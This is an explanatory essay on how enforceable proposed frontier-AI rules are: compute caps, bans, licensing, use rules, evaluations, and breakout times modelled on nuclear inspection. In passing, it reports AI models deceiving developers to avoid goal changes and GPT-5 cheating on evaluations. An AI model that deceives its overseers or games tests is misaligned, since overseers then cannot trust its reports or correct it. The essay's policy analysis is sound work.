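Enforcers of a ban like MIRI's have to do all three of Koopmanschap and Barten's jobs, at a scale where hidden sites are hardest to find. Because MIRI's draft also bans research that advances toward superintelligence, they have to watch people too. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the relevant hardware companies,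 and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

The draft proposes concentrating on the smaller groups. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. The draft predicts that a determined intelligence service would notice a large secret project. But it concedes that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue an alternative approach to AI, and inspectors would have no chip registry to help detect them.

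Krueger's plan to dismantle the chip supply chain would gradually reduce what has to be watched, but it would start with the same 20.2 million chips to account for.

### A high cap: large clusters

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a cap in its 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and let AI capabilities rise gradually under a shared ceiling. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections.

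Critics called AI chip regulation a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) compares it to American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections. AI chips have fewer factories, and larger companies own them. Households would stay outside the system. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's supply, too many to enlist in secret. The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale.

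This comparison works for routine enforcement, but missing chips could alarm a rival superpower in a way that a pharmacist's missing Xanax would not. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan needs declarations covering about 99 percent of global AI compute, and that each country would still have to trust the other's initial declaration, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. The arithmetic supports this worry, since one percent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months. A high cap makes the search easier mainly because so many chips in one place would be conspicuous. If an owner could spread them across many small sites and still train efficiently, much of that advantage would disappear.

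### Licensing: a few developers, and anyone without a licence

A licensing authority has few companies to watch at first, since few train frontier models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power check for this notification before they provide a large cluster. The system would at first cover only large training runs, which spares smaller developers. Cloud companies would do much of the monitoring, as banks do when they check their customers' identities.

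The authority then has to look inside each licensed company. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) proposes interviews with staff, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. Scher and Thiergart add that evaluators need to confirm that the model they test is the one the company deploys. If the licence also restricts how the company runs the model, the authority has to account for every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a few secure data centres and watching those closely, but this becomes impossible once a developer publishes the weights.

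The authority also has to search for unlicensed developers, who are as hard to find as people breaking a ban at the same threshold. Existing laws rely on what developers report, so they don't show how well governments would manage this search. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check a developer's compute figures.

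Koonin also points out that bank supervision works because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI company that dislikes its supervisor could move abroad, spread its work across countries or publish its models. It would still need chips abroad, so a licensing authority has more leverage if the countries that make and host the chips cooperate.

### Use-based rules: deployers and users

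A rule on use can apply wherever someone runs a model. Scher and Thiergart observe that people can run small models on personal laptops, and neither satellites nor a chip registry will show what they ask. When a company hosts the model, it can do some of the monitoring. According to reports that Astral Codex Ten quotes, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who later killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, after the account's posts described gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities, and the company decided against it. OpenAI could see the conversations because they took place on its own service, but it would not have seen them if the person had used a downloaded model.

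Enforcers don't always need to see everything, however. An employer that rejects job applicants or a bank that refuses loans is easy to identify, and the people affected may complain. A regulator can investigate a sample of such companies and deter many of the others, and each violation it misses does limited harm. Koonin can therefore reasonably call domestic use regulation feasible even though it covers so many people. Sampling works poorly against someone who uses AI to design a pathogen, because a single missed case could be a catastrophe.

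For a few dangerous uses, enforcers may be able to watch something other than AI. Koonin suggests requiring companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences. Inspectors could then visit those companies instead of reading everyone's chatbot conversations. Koonin warns, however, that AI may help people design sequences that the screening doesn't recognise. A use-based rule can leave enforcers with few places to watch if the use depends on a scarce physical service, but most uses don't depend on one.

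### From the smallest surface to the largest

If the threshold is around 10²⁷ FLOP, a capability cap requires the least monitoring: enforcers must watch large clusters, the factories that supply them, and the stock of chips that could form a hidden cluster of that size. Licensing at the same threshold comes second, because it requires the same monitoring plus any checks inside licensed companies. A training ban at that threshold is the same as the cap, but also banning research would add thousands of people to watch and probably put the ban third. General use-based rules require the most monitoring, since they cover every organisation and person that uses AI for a regulated purpose.

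Lowering the compute threshold changes how the options rank by the amount of monitoring they need. At 10²⁴ FLOP, enforcing a ban that leaves chips in place requires a search for sites of about 120 H100s among tens of thousands of data centres and far more ordinary buildings. That is much more to watch than under licensing rules that begin at 10²⁷ FLOP. If the threshold fell far enough for ordinary computers to cross it, enforcers of a ban would also have to monitor homes and offices, and Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone could do this. Use-based rules need almost the same monitoring whatever the threshold, so lowering it would bring the monitoring needed for a ban closer to theirs.

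## How much judgment does each option demand?

After inspectors find a training run, someone has to decide whether it broke the rule, and the developer or its government may dispute that decision. How much they can dispute depends largely on what the rule limits. A limit on training compute, measured in FLOP, leaves less room for dispute than a limit on how dangerous a model can be.

### Bans defined by their outcome

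Some campaigners want an international ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), a lawyer on the forum LessWrong criticises proposals that define AGI as something like "whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction". Enforcers would have to decide whether a particular system could wipe out humanity. The lawyer argues that they could not apply the rule until extinction had happened, when nobody would be left to enforce it.

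This goes slightly too far, because the word "could" lets enforcers act on a forecast. But their whole case would then rest on it. Prosecution and defence experts would disagree about whether the system would escape human control, and the judge would have no test for deciding who was right.

Courts routinely apply vague definitions, such as when deciding whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. The lawyer replies that society can absorb a court's mistake about one killing, and that the prospect of prison discourages people from testing where the line is. A company that risks only a fine has less to fear. The lawyer compares this to multinationals that stay just inside tax law and get away with perhaps 80 percent of what lawmakers wanted to prevent.

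A reader of *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* on Substack, who works in Tokyo, offered Japan's tax authority as a counterexample. The authority keeps the boundaries of its rules vague and penalises companies that follow the text of a rule while defeating its purpose. It also publishes answers to corporate lawyers' questions, but doesn't consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. The reader thought an AI authority could work the same way. Perhaps it could within one country, where companies have to accept its decisions, but not between rival governments.

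A ban on superintelligence, much like a ban on extinction, would require enforcers to make difficult judgments. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants such a ban. MIRI's definition of superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, is among the clearer ones, but an enforcer would still have to decide which humans to compare the system with, how large a lead is substantial, and which tasks count. A developer could also keep its model outside the definition by leaving it bad at a single task.

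MIRI's draft agreement avoids this difficulty for training runs, which it limits by FLOP, but not for research. Officials would have to judge whether a new algorithm brings superintelligence closer, without an existing superintelligence for comparison.

### Bans and caps on countable things

The lawyer wants drafters to follow nuclear agreements, which cover things that come before a catastrophe: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Not all of these are legal limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium figures to plan its inspections, and the missile figures come from export guidelines. But they show how experts can settle a hard question in advance, so that inspectors only have to weigh and measure.

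The lawyer also recommends strict liability, which applies regardless of intent or care. Under European product law, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every possible precaution. With strict liability, enforcers of AI rules would not have to argue about what a developer meant to build.

Enforcers of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit only have to determine whether a training run exceeded it. This still leaves some room for dispute, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list several things a law would have to settle. For example, developers often train a model on text written by another model, and the law has to say whether the computation used to generate that text counts. If a developer spends 8 × 10²³ FLOP on training and 3 × 10²³ on generating the training data, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁴, so the developer has broken the law only if generating the data counts.

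A training-compute threshold also requires a decision on whether failed experiments on a model count, and on what should happen if models start learning continuously while people use them, since nearly all the computation a model ever does might then count as training. The hardest example involves AI that does research. A large, regulated model might discover a more efficient design, which its developer could use to train a powerful new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the second model inherits the status of the first, and how much human researchers must contribute before it doesn't.

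Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that each of these questions has many possible answers and that training methods change quickly, not that the questions are unanswerable. Two American states could put the same number in their laws and still disagree about whether a particular model is covered. But these are mostly disagreements about definitions, which drafters can settle before the law takes effect. Once they have chosen a way of counting, two inspectors with the same records should reach the same total.

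### How compute drifts away from capability

Drafters chose FLOP because it used to give regulators a fairly good idea of what a model could do. Researchers had found "scaling laws" that predict a model's performance from the amount of computation and data in its pretraining (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

Better algorithms are only one of the developments that have weakened this connection. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that reinforcement learning can add a great deal of ability for relatively few extra FLOP. Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which improves its performance on many tasks without changing its training compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model can pick up much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost.

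Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. At that rate, the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 81 in four years. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow models as capable as those that once needed about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To keep the permitted ability constant, governments would have to lower the limit to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

The governments would first have to agree on the yearly improvement factor. If one believes it is two and the other believes it is four, their limits after four years would be about 6 × 10²² and 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixteenfold difference. Neither estimate is easy to prove, because developers keep their best algorithms secret. Inspectors could enforce whichever limit the governments chose by counting FLOP, but choosing each new limit would take judgment.

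Drafters also have to judge whether a threshold should move up or down over time. Critics of California's SB 1047 complained that its threshold would cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper, and legislators responded by adding a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. According to Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, her bill, the FRONTIER Act, would similarly let officials raise its thresholds. Raising a threshold makes sense for a law meant to burden only the largest developers, but a cap meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach has to be lowered.

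### Lines drawn in capability

If FLOP is a poor proxy, drafters could name the dangerous abilities themselves. The lawyer prefers this approach and suggests, as illustrations, an AI system's ability to copy itself without human help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. The lawyer thinks policymakers will settle for compute thresholds if nobody gives them something better, and that companies will find ways around the thresholds.

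A draft bill from the Center for AI Policy used both a compute threshold and a capability test. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, it would have classed a system as "medium-concern" if its final training run used at least 10²⁴ FLOP. The next tier covered systems at or very near the frontier and systems with at least one capability that could pose major security risks. An official could place a system in the medium-concern tier using the developer's records. To place one in the higher tier, the official would need to show what the model can do, what someone could do with it, and that the resulting risk is major.

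Ball and Ramakrishnan think triggers based on a model's dangerous properties are worse than compute thresholds, at least for now. Researchers disagree about how to measure these properties and which ones would matter. Experiments have shown models deceiving their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but people dispute whether the models would behave that way outside the laboratory. Abilities also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if the law covers a developer only when its model is found to be dangerous, the developer has a reason not to look for dangers.

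It may even be unclear what inspectors should test. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Caputo notices a similar gap in European law, which refers to AI "models" although systems and agents built from several parts may become more important sources of risk.

A test score would make a capability limit look more exact. Another reader of the lawyer's post described a proposal to ban training any model that has more than 10¹² weights, takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or is "expected to exceed" 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. Checking the first two limits requires only counting, but the third requires forecasting an exam result, and a developer could train its model to miss some questions. A score limit can also become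 outdated quickly, since OpenAI reported 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in 2023.

Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like temperature's, on which one extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. One more point on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may reflect a tiny improvement or an enormous one. Scores can still rank models, so an enforcer could apply a rule that no model may score higher than a particular existing one. But a rule about how fast AI may improve would need such a scale.

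*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House of Representatives. The bill would let officials at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit either how fast their models' capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them. Officials could use company records to enforce a limit on inputs. If they limited capability growth instead, a company could reasonably ask what counts as, for example, 10 percent growth.

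The draft would also let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Someone would then have to judge what counts as meaningful, for example whether a researcher who approves a hundred AI-designed experiments in a morning is providing it.

### What evaluations can prove

Under a licensing system, showing that a developer released a model without a licence takes little judgment, much like showing that someone drove without one. Deciding whether a developer deserves a licence does require judgment, based mainly on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

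An evaluation can prove that a model has an ability, because the model demonstrates it. It is harder to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which an authority must do to establish that the model is safe. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time, and someone may find a better way to use it a month later. Models also sometimes cheat on tests, as METR found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 (*Progress Report*, 2025).

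METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, often expresses ability as a time horizon: the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If this trend holds, the horizon of the newest models more than triples during a six-month licensing review. To test models with such long horizons, evaluators need tasks that would take a skilled person days and still have answers they can check.

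Developers have the same trouble. Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in August 2026, covering the previous six months. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models did too well on them for the scores to distinguish one model from another. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its safety filters had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Such gaps are a difficulty for an authority that relies on developers to report their own problems.

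METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had already criticised the evidence in an earlier risk report from February. It pointed out that surveys like those Anthropic had used seldom produce well-calibrated answers, and objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it completely.

The disagreement continued after the August report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In November, METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's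 help with the research.

Anthropic and METR both use the word "twice", but they measure different things, so both could be right. Anthropic compared its research with that of an imaginary company without AI assistance, while METR compared models' recent progress with their earlier progress. If a licence required a developer to stop when AI doubles the speed of its research, the developer and the regulator could each cite a careful measurement and reach opposite conclusions.

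Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A domestic regulator could read such material in confidence, but a rival government couldn't, and a company would resist showing it in open court.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. The policy applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Relying on a forecast is sensible when a company applies its own policy, because it can prepare before the danger arrives. A regulator would find it harder to impose the same conclusion on an unwilling developer, which could answer that no current model meets the description.

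### Who decides under the American proposals

By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would give the government some power to block dangerous models. The bills differ in who tests the models and what the government must show before blocking one.

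Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill then in Congress.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What it takes to block one | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Nothing further: a developer can't release a model without approval | The government |
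| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | A judgment that the model seems unacceptably dangerous | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Independent verification organisations with a government licence | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The Commerce Secretary, subject to court review |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who need no licence | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | A court |

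Enforcers would face much the same scientific uncertainty under each of these proposals. But if nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, the MONITOR Act keeps it off the market until someone approves it, while Anthropic's draft lets the company release it because the government can't prove its case.

The word "imminent" makes the government's job even harder. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. To issue an emergency order, the Secretary has to find that the risk is present or impending. This is a milder form of the problem with banning AI that could cause extinction. The closer a legal test is to the harm itself, the later anyone can prove that a model has met it. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power also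 depends on urgency. It applies to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Emergency orders under the July FRONTIER text would also expire, provisional ones after 45 days and final ones after 90, and the Secretary would need a fresh finding to renew a final order. The developer could demand a speedy hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. These are ordinary protections against abuse of power, but with them officials might have to win the same scientific argument several times a year.

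Outside emergencies, the verification organisations would assess whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $100 million to society and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model fails. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $10 million and the model passes. Nobody can currently measure such small probabilities for AI, so two honest assessors could easily disagree.

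For weapons, the July text counts only help that is "not otherwise publicly available". *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, shows how contestable that test can be. In an MIT exercise, students without scientific training spent an hour using chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and gave advice on making them. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. To restrict the chatbots, an official would have to show how much they added to what a determined student could find anyway.

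Guha and colleagues also doubted that any American agency had the resources to audit AI systems, and warned that the independence of outside auditors is notoriously difficult to ensure. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, draws the opposite conclusion from the difficulty of measuring AI. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he argues that lawmakers can't write perfect rules, so they should rely on a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggested that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a private testing industry that doesn't exist yet. Either way, it expects a testing requirement to have force only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with each release.

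Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. At the growth rate METR currently measures, AI time horizons would increase 32-fold in that time, so officials would probably have to replace any tests they wrote at the start.

### Rules on use

Use-based rules instead require enforcers to judge whether someone used AI for a regulated purpose and, if so, whether they met the duties that come with it. The first judgment is harder than it seems. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a bill the Texas legislature considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments whenever AI made a decision with a "material impact" on someone's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar things.

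The bill defined "decision" broadly enough to include small steps toward a final one. Because an algorithm decides who sees a job advertisement on social media, a small business might need an impact assessment to post one, and possibly to ask a chatbot to help draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that a court would have to find such results absurd to spare the employer. They also observe that the law would have made ordinary businesses answer technical questions about AI that experts struggle with.

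Much of this difficulty comes from writing rules that apply only when AI is used. A law against fraud applies whether the fraudster wrote the emails or had a chatbot write them, so nobody has to decide how much the AI contributed. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that many harmful uses, such as identity fraud, are already illegal. Guha and colleagues argue that regulators can sometimes address AI risks better by filling gaps in laws that don't focus on AI.

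Courts and specialised agencies have long experience applying vague duties in particular fields. A banking regulator that already examines whether lenders treat applicants unfairly can examine a lender that uses AI, though it may need help to understand the software. Lawyers know roughly which arguments succeed, and earlier cases narrow the dispute. A use-based rule can therefore require many judgments, but each is fairly manageable. No comparable experience or case law exists for deciding whether a frontier model is safe.

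But this experience helps only with harms that are visible when people use an AI system. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a model's tendency to deceive people would arise during training, and users would have little ability to detect it. Someone an AI system is defrauding may not know there is anything to report.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid many of these disputes by regulating large developers as companies, much as banking law does with large banks. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. An official could check this largely from accounts. The rule would apply whether the company spent the money on pretraining, reinforcement learning or a method not yet invented, and legislators would rarely need to revise the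 figure.

The company's duties could also extend to risks that testing a model would not reveal. A developer might fail to guard a valuable algorithm against foreign spies or to screen new employees who could sabotage its safety systems. Someone could steal the algorithm and build a dangerous model, even if every model the developer had trained was safe.

The sample text still leaves room for dispute. It covers research that aims, expressly or foreseeably, at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so a company could claim that its products are narrower. A company could also stay below the threshold by dividing a project among several firms. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counts affiliated companies together over three years. Its heaviest duties apply to groups with more than $10 billion in AI development spending and more than $5 billion in revenue.

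The larger limitation is that officials must still decide whether a covered company took adequate care, which can be as contestable as anything in a licensing system. A spending threshold would also miss a small developer that distilled a powerful model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal makes most sense for choosing whom to license or inspect, and is a poor substitute for a cap.

### From least judgment to most

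A ban or cap on something countable needs the least judgment. Krueger's proposed ban on making AI chips probably needs the least of all, because inspectors would only have to recognise a working factory. A fixed FLOP limit comes next. Governments would have to argue about the limit each time they revised it, but between revisions enforcers could mostly just count FLOPs.

Domestic licensing ranks next. Releasing a model without permission is easy to prove, and the hard argument about safety happens before release, while the developer waits for an answer. That advantage shrinks if the law puts the burden of proof on the government, as the July FRONTIER text and Anthropic's draft do. Between rival states, licensing would rank much lower, because each government would have to accept its rival's judgment of the rival's own models.

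Use-based rules rank next after domestic licensing in enforceability. They require more contestable decisions than any other option, but courts and agencies know how to make many of them. Capability caps rank below use-based rules until researchers agree on how to measure the abilities in question. Bans on research toward superintelligence also rank below use-based rules, and a ban on AI that could cause extinction ranks last.

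## How quickly could a violator get ahead?

Enforcers can prove a violation and still be too late to stop it. A developer that exceeds a compute limit may have a finished model by the time officials agree that it broke the rule, and if a government openly renounces a treaty, there is nothing to prove. Enforcement then depends on the breakout time, which is how long the violator needs to build the prohibited system. Nuclear inspectors have planned around this problem for decades, and much of their method applies to AI.

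### How nuclear inspectors plan for time

The IAEA checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. For planning, it uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg.

The agency then considers how long a country would need to turn the material into part of a weapon. Plutonium metal would take about a week. Low-enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of power stations, would take three months to a year because the country would first have to enrich it further. The IAEA therefore sets "timeliness goals" for detecting the loss of a significant quantity: one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to look most often where a country is closest to a bomb. Negotiators of the 2015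 nuclear deal with Iran reasoned similarly when they chose limits meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one weapon.

For AI, the equivalent of the significant quantity is the compute needed to train a dangerous model. A government with 100,000 AI chips and a capable model is like a country with a store of plutonium, while one with neither is like a country with uranium ore in the ground. The comparison is weaker for trained models. Inspectors can seal or remove a stock of plutonium, but a developer can copy a model's weights to other buildings, and nobody can be sure of finding every copy.

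Detecting a violation is also only the first step. Gan points to a 1989 American assessment of START, the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment treated collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. An AI rule can work only if the total time needed to detect a violation, decide on a response and carry it out is shorter than the breakout time.

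### How long a forbidden training run takes

The times below assume that each chip does 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s.

| Chips in the cluster | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 12 days | about 32 years |
| 10,000 | about 28 hours | about three years |
| 100,000 | under three hours | about four months |

Suppose a violator starts a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 chips, which takes 116 days. Inspectors notice on day 60, governments take 30 days to agree on a response, and shutting off the site takes another 20. The run stops on day 110, six days before it would have finished, so another week of negotiation would have let the violator complete it. With only 10,000 chips, the same process would stop the run almost three years before it finished.

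Detection could be much faster at a site that already has inspectors. Under the plan in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, they would work alongside data-centre staff, question employees and examine the hardware, which would make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. This would shorten the first 60 days in the example, but not the 30 days of argument between governments.

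A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1,000 chips only 12 days, so it could start and finish between monthly inspections. But one run of that size gives the violator little, because it is smaller than the run that produced DeepSeek-R1. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is useful mainly because a violator breaks it long before doing serious harm. If the danger starts around 10²⁷ FLOP, a violator with 100,000 chips breaks the ban within three hours but needs nearly four months to reach the dangerous level.

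A cap just below the dangerous level leaves much less time, because a violator can start from a lawfully trained model. Suppose developers may train up to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer at the cap can load its saved weights and reach the dangerous level with another 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 12 days on the same 100,000 chips.

These times shrink as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's researchers cite, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁶ in two years. The cluster of 10,000 chips could then train it in about four months instead of three years. A violator that steals a finished model can skip training.

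### Why a pause becomes easier to break

Gan's model of a pause between a leading country and a rival adds two factors to this calculation. The rival learns from the leader as well as from its own research, and both countries keep accumulating chips while they comply with the pause.

Gan scores capability from 0, for AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month the rival's score rises by the sum of two amounts:

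rival's progress = its own research + 10.6 percent of the gap between it and the leader

The rival's own research speeds up as it gets more computing power and better models. It also gains from what Gan calls diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader through channels such as published research. At the start, diffusion adds about 0.0062 a month and the rival's own research adds about 0.0014, so diffusion supplies 81 percent of its progress.

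If the leader stops, the rival closes the gap quickly at first. But when only half the gap is left, diffusion adds half as much, and near the end the rival depends almost entirely on its own slower research. This is why a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. In a simpler version of the model, where the rival's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

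T = ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops.

If both countries agree to pause and the rival later cheats in secret, the gap when it starts cheating is the same size as on the first day. But Gan assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months during the pause. In his model, quadrupling the chips doubles the pace of research, so a rival that starts cheating after two years does its own research four times as fast as it could have on the first day.

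The rival's catch-up time is also the most that the leader has to respond. To deter cheating, inspectors need some chance of finding it within that time, and Gan derives the rate of detection they would need:

| Months into the pause | Rival's catch-up time (months) | Detection rate needed to deter cheating (per month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 |
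| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 |

With the payoffs Gan chose, a 32 percent chance of detection is always enough to deter cheating. But inspectors have less time to reach it as the rival's catch-up time shrinks, so they must search harder, which costs more. Neither country will pay for a detection rate above about 0.0556 a month, because above that, monitoring costs more than the country gains from avoiding a race. Deterrence requires the detection rate multiplied by the window to be at least 0.383, so the critical window at that maximum rate is 6.89 months. The rival's catch-up time falls to that length after 18.9 months.

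Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause going through month 31.8, while doubling it means the countries never agree to a pause. A slow response also shortens the pause. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme after an alarm, the limit moves from month 18.9 to 14.8, and if it needs two, to 10.9. The two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months because it uses up the window every time, however quickly inspectors find the violation.

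There is even less time to detect a violation when the rivals are more evenly matched. If the rival had as many chips as the leader but was still six months behind, it could break the pause on the first day and catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at Gan's baseline cost the two countries could never sustain an agreement.

Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and he writes that no evidence guides the values he gave to survival and to control of the future. He also assumes that the leader loses as soon as the rival overtakes it. In his simulation of a 36-month pause, a rival that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts after the pause ends and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. Whether the cheating was worthwhile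 then depends on what the rival could do with a temporary lead.

The direction of the effect is much more secure than the dates. It depends on one assumption, that chips keep accumulating. In this model, a pause that also froze the number of chips would keep the window at 12 months. Gan also draws a lesson about deadlines for inspectors. A promise to detect violations within a year suits the start of the pause, but if the rival starts cheating in month 12, inspectors could find out ten months later, within their deadline but more than a month after the rival had pulled ahead. Inspectors would need stricter deadlines as the pause went on, much as the IAEA has stricter goals for plutonium than for reactor fuel.

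### A covert project under Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, contains the most detailed account so far of how a cheating government would fare. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how the agreement starts. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents make the first declarations, and all new training stops while the two countries fit each other's data centres with devices that can confirm the halt. Development resumes in these monitored data centres in 2030, with the research open to everyone, and pauses in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts.

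Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the scenario, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* also models a Chinese government that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. Such a government could probably divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, with a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

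If one secret site could hold all these chips, they would finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight days. Yet Astral Codex Ten reports that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate is much longer because it covers all the research needed to get from today's AI to something far beyond human experts, which takes many experiments and training runs.

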